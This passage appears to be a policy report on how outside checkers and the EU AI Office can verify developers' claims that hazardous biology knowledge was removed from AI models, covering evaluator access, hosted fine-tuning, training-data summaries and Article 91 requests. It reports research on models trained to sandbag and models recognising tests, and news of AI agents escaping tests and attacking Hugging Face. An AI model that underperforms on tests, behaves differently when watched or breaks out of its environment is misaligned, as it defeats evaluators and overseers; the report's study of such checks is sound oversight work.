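Developers' main objection to giving evaluators deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. An evaluator with access to activations and gradients, the signals that guide training, might recover parts of the weights. A helpful-only model is also dangerous, since a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.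 This objection is serious when the capability is hazardous, because a leak could do more harm than the false claim the test was meant to catch.

The resources needed for deeper access are a weaker objection. Deeper access does take up the developer's staff time, and it is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to work with it. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, while the EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. But fine-tuning takes little computation, and Che and colleagues' tampering attacks needed less than the best prompt attacks.

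Strong prompting can also help a checker predict how badly a model would do under its worst prompt attack. When Che and colleagues predicted this from the results of four other prompt attacks, their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true figure. Replacing some of those four with tampering attacks raised the correlation only to 0.83.

How much access the test needs depends largely on what the developer wants to do with the claim. If it wants to block fewer questions on its own service, the threat is a user who can only prompt the model, and strong prompting with the filters off comes close to testing that. If it wants to loosen security around the weights, the threat is a thief who could fine-tune them, which prompting cannot test. In both cases, API access can show that the model still has the capability but cannot prove that it is gone.

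### Testing without handing over the weights

Developers can give a checker more access than the public API allows, in several ways, without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a research API through which auditors run whatever analysis they like but can't copy the model. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. They also suggest hosting auditors in secure rooms at the developer's offices, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or so inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that on-site testing is better but consider it unfeasible for now. They concentrate on remote testing, where the main dangers are model theft, tampering and data leaks.

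Secure hardware could remove some of the need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. In the design proposed in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test. The environment runs the test and publishes the results with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights and code. Neither side sees what the other loaded, and users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) reports that current Nvidia, Intel and AMD hardware can seal the whole process of running a model, and predicts that leading developers will offer this soon. A recovery test, however, also has to train the model inside the environment. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient and less burdensome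 before anyone can rely on them at scale. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

They consider the middle level, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning, "clearly within reach" for leading companies today. OpenAI already lets outsiders fine-tune some of its models, including GPT-3.5, on their own data, so the infrastructure exists. For most removal claims, this is the most realistic level of access a checker can request.

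### How hosted fine-tuning can mislead

Developers usually screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, and a screen built to stop misuse will also stop a recovery test. If a checker uploads 1,000 virology abstracts and the screen silently drops 950, the checker will believe that the model withstood 1,000 examples when it withstood only 50. This is why Charnock and colleagues specify *unfiltered* fine-tuning. A checker should ask how many examples actually reached the model. A trial run on a harmless subject doesn't prove that the service works, because harmless text wouldn't trigger the screen.

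A cap on the number of fine-tuning steps matters more as the removal method improves. Sixteen steps undid most of the unlearning that Che and colleagues tested, so a test under even a tight cap would probably have exposed the weakness. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 10,000 steps, and a service that stops at 500 can't test a claim of that kind.

The checker also needs to know which model the developer is fine-tuning. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes commercial providers that might secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one advertised, or switch to a differently fine-tuned version when demand is high. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects substitution from the text alone, by calculating how likely the advertised model was to write it. But the method requires a local copy of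 that model's weights, which a checker limited to hosted fine-tuning doesn't have. Honest providers also vary settings without documenting them, and a naive comparison can mistake that for cheating. Both papers concern paying customers rather than safety tests, where a developer could also use the wrong model by accident, for example by fine-tuning last month's checkpoint. The access agreement should name the checkpoint and its hash, although without secure hardware the checker has to trust the developer's claim that the hash belongs to the model on the server.

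The developer can usually see the test as well, because it receives the training file and, as soon as the checker asks them, the scoring questions. Holding back the questions until fine-tuning has finished makes it harder to prepare the model for them, but once the checker has asked them, it should not reuse them. The developer could also repeat its unlearning after the checker's fine-tuning, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* recommends for commercial services.

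Nearly all of these problems lower the score. A checker who recovers the knowledge through a hosted service can therefore be fairly confident in the result, after ruling out the wrong checkpoint and new learning. Failure to recover it is much weaker evidence, so the checker should report the number of accepted examples, the steps and the checkpoint alongside the score.

### Models that underperform when tested

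Researchers call it sandbagging when a model does worse on a test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer can cause this by accident, for example through shallow unlearning, which hides a capability without removing it.

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind contest to see whether evaluators could catch models trained to underperform. One team prepared five models. Unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, one named Cedar underperformed on many tasks and one named Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract suspicion. At first, the evaluators had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights, but could not train the models. They classified one of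 the five correctly, suspected all three honest models, and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. The team that prepared the models had trained Cedar to imitate a much weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

In the second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, so they detected that it had been underperforming. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks. A later check showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points. Training on unrelated tasks did not expose Oak, and training the models not to refuse exposed neither Oak nor Cedar.

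This is good evidence for hosted fine-tuning, because the evaluators had the weights from the start but lacked permission to train. But a gain after training doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Oak had been holding back only 13 points, and one of the honest models gained 10 points on a science test. The rules also barred the evaluators from comparing the models with their originals. A checker who has the earlier checkpoint can give it the same training and see how much it gains.

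The method also needs correct answers to train on. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations often bring back a hidden ability in full, but that fine-tuning may be unreliable without them. For weapons knowledge, somebody would have to write those demonstrations and keep them secure. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons, and both of their underperformers came from the same 70-billion-weight Llama model. They also knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had genuinely lost a capability, as an official judging a removal claim would need to do, so they limited how much ability the honest models could lose during preparation.

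Models can also tell when they are being tested, as Apollo Research found with Muse Spark. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A multiple-choice virology exam must be among the easiest tests to recognise.

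It is less clear whether models act on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much the same anyway. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that evaluators who have not measured the difference between test and normal behaviour should make narrower claims. For removal claims, that means reporting "scored 26% on this test" rather than "lacks the knowledge", at least until someone has tried to train the knowledge back.

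### Matching the claim to the test

Refuting a claim usually takes less access than supporting one, so the table lists the two separately.

| The developer's claim | Test | Minimum access to refute it | Minimum access to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the product cannot get hazardous help from it | Strong prompt attacks on the live product, with its search and other tools switched on | Public API | API with filters off, as well as the live product |
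| The model itself lacks the knowledge, for whatever reason | Unseen questions to a helpful-only version, then fine-tuning on a few correct answers | API with refusals and filters off | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the developer's servers, with a comparison model |
| Unlearning removed the knowledge | Fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and scoring on unrelated ones, with the same training for the original | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Full weights and the checkpoint from before unlearning |
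| Data filtering kept the model from learning it | Recovery test at a stated budget, compared with an unfiltered twin or a model of similar ability | API with refusals and filters off, if the model scores well; otherwise fine-tuning | Full weights, a comparison model and the filtering records |
| Customers' fine-tuning will not bring it back | Fine-tuning on harmless and on related text, up to the service's limits | The fine-tuning service that customers use | The same service, with the checkpoint and accepted examples disclosed |
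| It would stay removed if the weights leaked | Long fine-tuning runs with many settings, counting the best result | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Full weights |

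## Reading the EU public summary of training content

Before asking a developer for anything, a checker can read the training data summary that the AI Act requires the developer to publish. Article 53(1)(d) requires "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" that follows a template from the AI Office. Open-weight models need one too, although the Act exempts some of them from other documentation requirements. The developer must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model.

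The summary is of limited use for checking a removal claim. A developer that filtered out hazardous but lawful biology papers may not have to say so, and the template does not require it to report the filter's threshold, its error rate or the share of documents removed.

### The template, part by part

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form in three parts.

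Part 1 covers the provider, the model, the date it went on the EU market and the amount of training data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model". For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If a provider collected 15 trillion tokens and filtered out 8% of them, about the share of documents that the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed, the remaining 13.8 trillion would fall in the same box as the original 15 trillion. The provider does not have to report the amount before filtering, and it describes the types of content in general terms, such as "scientific text".

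Part 2 covers the sources, and the required detail depends on the kind of source. The provider must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for that medium after filtering. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion. A collection of ten million biology papers, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to 100 billion, so a general description would be enough. For licensed data, such as a journal publisher's archive, the provider only has to state that it has licences and tick the medium.

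The rules are stricter for websites the provider crawled itself. The provider must name its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Part 2 also covers user data, synthetic data (text or images generated by other AI models) and any other sources.

Part 3 covers data processing. It has fields on respecting copyright opt-outs and removing illegal content, and an optional field for other information. In the illegal-content field, the provider gives a "general description" of its measures, "such as blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers". Hazardous-data filters use the same tools, so this field looks more useful for verifying capability-removal claims than it is.

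The summary must cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model looks up while in use. It has no field for unlearning. Text used to make a model unlearn a subject would seem to count as training data, but the developer does not have to explain what the text was for. A company that modifies somebody else's model, and becomes the provider of the result, names the original model and reports only the data it used for the modification. If it made an open-weight model unlearn biology, its summary would not cover the pretraining data from which the model learned biology.

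### Whether a developer has to mention a hazardous-data filter

The wording of Article 53(1)(d) suggests that the summary need not cover documents a developer filtered out, because the duty concerns content *used* for training and filtering removes documents before that use.

The field on illegal content does not change this. It concerns content that is illegal under EU law, and the template's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A published paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is lawful, so it falls outside the field. Instructions for making hazardous substances for terrorist purposes fall within it, because EU law treats them as terrorist content. A developer that removed such instructions should describe the removal in this field, but only in general terms.

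The template also excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model" from the same field. The example is about increasing capability, so someone could argue that the exclusion does not apply to a filter meant to reduce a capability. This would not help a checker much, because the field would still cover only illegal content.

The best argument that developers must disclose filtering rests on the template's field for large public datasets. A developer that used only part of a dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". A developer that downloads Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and drops the hazardous documents has arguably used only part of it. However, the template treats filtering as ordinary preparation, and a filtered copy does not count as a new dataset. The notice also says the Commission wanted to protect "the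 precise manner in which providers curate the data". Even if the argument succeeded, the developer could probably comply with one sentence saying that it excluded documents a classifier flagged as hazardous. The instruction does not apply to licensed archives or to pages the developer crawled itself.

A developer may describe a hazardous-data filter in the optional field, but no field in the template specifically covers the filter's thresholds, its error rates or the amount of data removed.

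The gaps exist because the template is meant chiefly to help copyright holders. Recital 107, the passage of the Act that explains the duty, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that people can enforce their rights. The Commission's notice requires specific details only where people need them for that purpose, and otherwise protects trade secrets, including the exact mix of sources. Copyright holders need to know whether a developer copied their work, but they don't need the error rate of its virology classifier. The notice does list research into "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used" among the benefits of transparency, so the Commission considered safety to some extent, but it did not add a field for it to the template.

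The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether particular works went into the training data.

### What developers have published

The largest developers were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reported that a search in January found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

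They found four summaries, from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on up to 242 criteria taken from the template. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had trained on public data was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

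Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued to track the summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries an average grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By autumn 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The AI Office is now looking into compliance, and in August it sent requests to developers without summaries.

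OpenAI is the most useful developer to examine because it has publicly claimed to filter hazardous data. In the model card for gpt-oss, its August 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). But gpt-oss is one of the 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab could not find a summary, so readers cannot compare the claim with the summary that should accompany the model.

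OpenAI has published summaries for later models. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
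| Crawled websites | Categories only, including academic, research and patent repositories | Categories only, including technical documentation, reference sites and maths sites |
| Filtering in general | "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | Nothing outside the field on illegal content |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters, keyword rules and classifiers | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |
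| Hazardous biology or chemistry | No mention | No mention |
| Optional field | "N/A" | "Not applicable" |

Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's "safety" filtering means removing bioweapons material, sexual abuse images or abusive language. The phrase "may include" leaves open whether OpenAI used classifiers on Astra's data at all. The AI Accountability Lab found similar wording elsewhere, including in Microsoft's summaries.

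OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes filtering in the same words as the Astra summary, so the two summaries would not show whether OpenAI changed its filter between the models. The GPT-5.5 summary is marked as version 1 and dated 29 July 2026, more than three months after the model went on the EU market and four days before the AI Office could enforce the duty.

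Anthropic's silence on hazardous data is harder to interpret. The Opus 5 summary doesn't claim that any was removed, and Anthropic's published filtering research used experimental models. Anthropic may not have filtered hazardous data from Opus 5's training data, or may have done so and left it out of the summary, as the template allows. Developers sometimes omit even what the template requires. For example, the AI Accountability Lab found no relevant measures in the illegal content section of xAI's summary for Grok. A checker should therefore not treat silence as evidence that a developer did no filtering.

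High grades can't replace evidence either, because they measure how well a provider filled in the template. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the summary 56% for transparency overall but 90% for the part on data processing. That part consists of a short passage on crawler opt-outs, one sentence on illegal content and an optional field marked "Not applicable".

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright risk. A developer worried about lawsuits has good reason to be vague in a document written for copyright holders, even if more detail would support its safety claims.

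### What a checker can still use

A list of sources can contradict a developer's claim to have excluded an entire source or subject. For example, a developer that says its model was not trained on research biology would need to explain why its summary mentions academic repositories and scientific text. Listing a website is consistent with filtering individual documents, because a filter can remove some of the site's papers and keep the rest. A site's absence from the list is weak evidence that its papers were excluded, since they may have come through Common Crawl or a licensed archive.

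The list of crawled domains would be the most useful part of the summary, but by August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named the websites it crawled. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave categories where the template requires domain names. Most providers that used Common Crawl also did not name the version. If they did, anyone could download that version, run a keyword filter over a sample and estimate how much hazardous material it contained. A checker could then ask the developer what share it removed and judge whether that figure is plausible given the estimate.

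The section on synthetic data can also help, because it shows which older models to ask about. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for Astra. If a developer filters hazardous papers out of its web data but trains on text from an older, unfiltered model, some of the hazardous knowledge might return. The summary cannot show whether this happened.

The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular website that the summary does not list. A publisher of virology journals could ask whether a provider trained on its site. The recommendation is voluntary, and a safety researcher with no rights in the papers may not qualify as a rightsholder. Anyone verifying a removal claim can also compare the EU summary with the training-data documentation that California law requires.

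The vague phrases in a summary are a good starting point for an information request, the Commission's power to demand documents under Article 91. For a model whose developer reports "safety filtering", a checker could ask:

- Which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects did the filter target, and who chose them?
- Which versions of Common Crawl and which other datasets did the developer filter, and how much text did each contain before and after?
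- Did the filter also cover licensed archives, user data, synthetic data and the text used for fine-tuning?
- What keywords or classifier did the developer use, and at what threshold?
- How many hazardous documents did the filter miss in a hand-checked sample of real training data?
- Which versions of the model do these answers cover?

The last question matters especially for OpenAI, which states that Astra's summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the answers reveal major sources that the summary left out, the developer has a problem beyond its removal claim, because the European Commission's notice requires providers to report accurately and in good faith.

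## Requesting documents from the developer under the EU AI Act

If a public training summary leaves questions open, the European Commission can put them to the developer in an information request under Article 91 of the AI Act. Only the Commission can send these requests, and its AI Office handles them. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Office, can ask the Commission, with reasons, to send one. Companies that build products on a model can also prompt a request by complaining that its developer has broken the Act.

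### Who the Commission can ask, and for what

The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that month, but the Commission marks no changes to Article 91.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request documents only from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" or its representative. It has to go through the developer to get records held by the firm that sold the training data, the cloud company that ran the training or the laboratory that tested the model. This limit matters when one company modifies another's model. A company that made an open-weight model unlearn virology, and became the provider of the result, can explain the unlearning but may know little about the original training data.

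The Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require the developer to draw up, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The second category is broad, but the information must relate to one of the developer's duties. This is easy to show for a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate such risks. If the developer relies on a filter to do that, the filter's performance bears on compliance. Article 55 doesn't apply to models without systemic risk. For those models, the Commission can ask whether the documentation describes the filter correctly, but it has a weaker basis for demanding proof that the filter worked.

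Article 91 covers requests for information, and it would be a stretch to read it as a power to make a developer run a recovery test it never ran or train a second version of the model on unfiltered data. A developer without results can truthfully reply that it has none, and the Commission then knows that the removal claim rests on no such test. If the Commission wants to run the test itself, it needs an access decision under Article 92.

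### Deadlines, dialogue and confidentiality

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a period for the reply, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article doesn't fix the length of that period. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, a developer can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline. The European Commission then weighs the developer's reasons against any harm to its investigation. The Commission does not have to open formal proceedings before sending a request. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

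The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request, but it doesn't have to. It also holds less formal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as a "first tool of choice". The Office may turn to its formal powers when these talks are not enough. Talking first is useful for checking a removal claim because a request must specify what the Office wants, and an official who doesn't know what records the developer keeps will probably write a vague request and get a vague answer. The drawback is that the developer learns early what the Office is interested in.

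Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets, but the law restricts what the Commission may do with the answers. Article 78 protects confidential information, and the Commission requires developers to send documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. Once formal proceedings are open, the Commission may disclose business secrets only under set rules. It can require a developer to identify each secret and justify the label, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the developer doesn't. A developer therefore cannot refuse to describe its classifier on the ground that the details are a trade secret, but the public will usually not see the description.

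### What the developer must already have on file

Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation, and Annex XI sets its minimum contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, every provider must include the listed items "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Some open-weight models outside the upper tier are exempt. Two points in Section 1 of the annex bear on filtering:

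- Point 2(b) covers training methods and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", in the wording that Prighter, a firm that represents providers, reproduces.
- Point 2(c), as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex XI* (2024), covers the type and provenance of the data and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering etc)". It goes on to the number of data points, their main characteristics, and how the developer obtained and selected the data.

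The annex therefore covers the design of a filter. The choice between a keyword list and a classifier, and the threshold at which the classifier discards a document, are design choices with a rationale. A developer that removed virology papers without recording how would struggle to show that its documentation was complete. The annex doesn't set a level of detail, so a developer could argue that a short paragraph is enough, but the reference to the model's risk profile weakens that argument for a model that could help with weapons.

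Point 2(c) covers how the developer curated the data but does not mention how well the curation worked. Section 1 does not clearly require the developer to report the filter's error rate or a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered data. Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk, also requires evaluation strategies and results. These should include the finished model's scores, but not necessarily a test of the filter. Unlearning changes the model rather than the data, so the developer's record of it should fall under training methods in point 2(b).

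The Commission can fill these gaps by asking for "additional information". The developer must already have the Annex XI documents, but it may need time to assemble anything else.

### What signatories of the Code owe as well

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out more specific commitments for models with systemic risk in its Safety and Security chapter. These commitments bind only the developers that signed it.

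Measure 5.1 of the Code lists filtering of training data among its safety mitigations, but its example is data that might produce "undesirable model propensities such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", meaning written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Because this example concerns how a model tends to behave and does not mention hazardous knowledge, a developer could argue that the measure was not written with virology filters in mind. That argument is weak because the list is only illustrative. The chapter also counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities among the sources of systemic risk, and a recital encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks while keeping useful biomedical abilities.

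The more useful part of Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer releases the model. This comes close to requiring a recovery test, particularly when the developer releases the weights. A signatory would struggle to call an open-weight model's safeguards robust if they relied on one of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues undid.

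Signatories then have to explain themselves in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations. It also gives:

- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the scoring, the elicitation and the differences between model versions;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
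- a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and with the model fully elicited;
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version. The interim version must justify the release but need not describe the mitigations in full, so the Office might not see the evidence for a filter until three weeks after the public can use the model. Measure 10.1 separately requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations and provide it on request.

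Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation, such as fine-tuning, that minimises the risk of underestimating a model or of the model sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their case for the model's acceptability depends on it, including with fine-tuning attacks. A single multiple-choice score doesn't meet that requirement if a developer calls a model acceptable mainly because a filter removed its biology knowledge.

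Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what evaluators need, including, as appropriate, the model's activations and gradients, relevant training data and past results. It also lists the model version "with the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only version. If the developer treats unlearning as a safety mitigation, the checkpoint from before unlearning also fits that description, and an evaluator could ask for it on that basis. A model trained on filtered data has no equivalent version unless the developer also trained a twin on unfiltered data. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It doesn't mention fine-tuning access, but evaluators must have adequate access to carry out the tests, and Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among the techniques.

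Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones, unless the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by its specific commitments. It still has to meet Article 55, and the Commission can ask how it tested its mitigations.

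### When a removal claim reduces a developer's duties

Developers have the most to gain from a removal claim when it exempts a model from the stricter rules, so these claims deserve the closest checking.

Article 52 offers the largest reduction. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Under the text published by the Commission, the developer may add "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The developer could cite a data filter as one such characteristic.

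On its own, that argument should rarely succeed. A biology filter does not address the other risks that the Code specifies, which are cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers also usually know before training ends that they will pass the 10^25 threshold. At that point the data has been filtered, but there is no finished model on which to run a recovery test. If the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, the provider can later ask for a reassessment. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*, the provider's reasons must be objective, detailed and new since the designation. A recovery test completed after the designation might qualify.

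The Code's "similarly safe or safer" route is easier to use because it works one risk at a time. A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", which can be one that was already on the market when the Code's chapter appeared in July 2025 or one whose full risk assessment found the risks acceptable. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known difference would materially increase the risk. For that risk, the developer can then skip outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give any outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards.

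A developer could use unlearning to exploit the benchmark condition. Suppose the reference model scores 55% on a biology test, and the new model scores 80% before unlearning, 27% after it, and 72% after a few steps of fine-tuning. The new model looks safer than the reference if the 27% score is used, but it is clearly more capable at 72%. The Code requires the developer to run these benchmarks under its general evaluation rules, which include state-of-the-art elicitation, so a checker can argue that the 72% score is the one that counts. The developer must justify any use of this route in the Model Report, so the AI Office should be able to see which score the developer used.

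The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment, which protects the weights from theft, if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. A claim to have removed biology knowledge shouldn't be enough to qualify, since the model may remain stronger in every other field.

### The requests sent so far

The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers and probably saw the letters, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn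 post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without saying when it sent them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), so the date of 24 August rests on Mätzler's account.

One of the two sets of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mondaq, the other set went to developers that had neither published a training summary nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

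The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a request under Article 91 is binding whatever its title. Under that article, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and neither the article nor the implementing regulation divides requests into types. Virkkunen had also announced, as Pisonero Hernández reported, that requests would "become mandatory" in August. The simple requests that Mondaq describes, which nobody has to answer, fall under Article 75(1), a separate power over certain AI systems. Every Article 91 request must state its legal basis, so an official or a developer in doubt can check which article the letter cites.

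The next requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the Commission before its powers began. On 6 November, the AI Office sent them further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had answered the first round and the Office was analysing the replies. The companies had been reporting incidents, but she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

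The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had called the Commission's action an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and investigations as a further possibility.

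None of the published accounts mentions a question about data filtering or unlearning. The closest is the August question about how companies use outside evaluators. The replies could show whether any independent evaluator had permission to fine-tune a model, but the Commission has not published them.

According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply to a model in testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office would normally have to wait for a model's release before formally checking a removal claim. Some lawyers dispute the Commission's wide reading of the Act for models still in testing.

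Even a full reply to a document request is the developer's own account. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, objected in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Bertuzzi (2026) also reported that an AI Office official said in March, before the powers applied, that larger developers had been hesitant to share information.

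### Questions for checking a filtering claim

The table expands the questions that a vague training summary raises into a fuller request and gives the legal basis for each item. Where that basis is the Code, a request to a developer that hasn't signed it should cite Article 55 instead.

| Question | Basis | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Which model versions does the claim cover, and which checkpoint did you test? | Code, Measures 7.1 and 7.3 | A named checkpoint with its hash, and any later training it received |
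| Which hazardous subjects did the filter target, and who chose them? | Annex XI, point 2(b) | A list that covers chemistry as well as biology, and the experts' qualifications |
| Which keywords or classifier did you use, at what threshold, and why? | Annex XI, points 2(b) and 2(c) | The method used for this model, and the alternatives you rejected |
| How much text did each source contain before and after filtering? | Annex XI, point 2(c) | Separate figures for web, licensed, user, synthetic and fine-tuning data |
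| How many hazardous documents did the filter miss? | Article 91, additional information | A count from a hand-checked sample of real training data |
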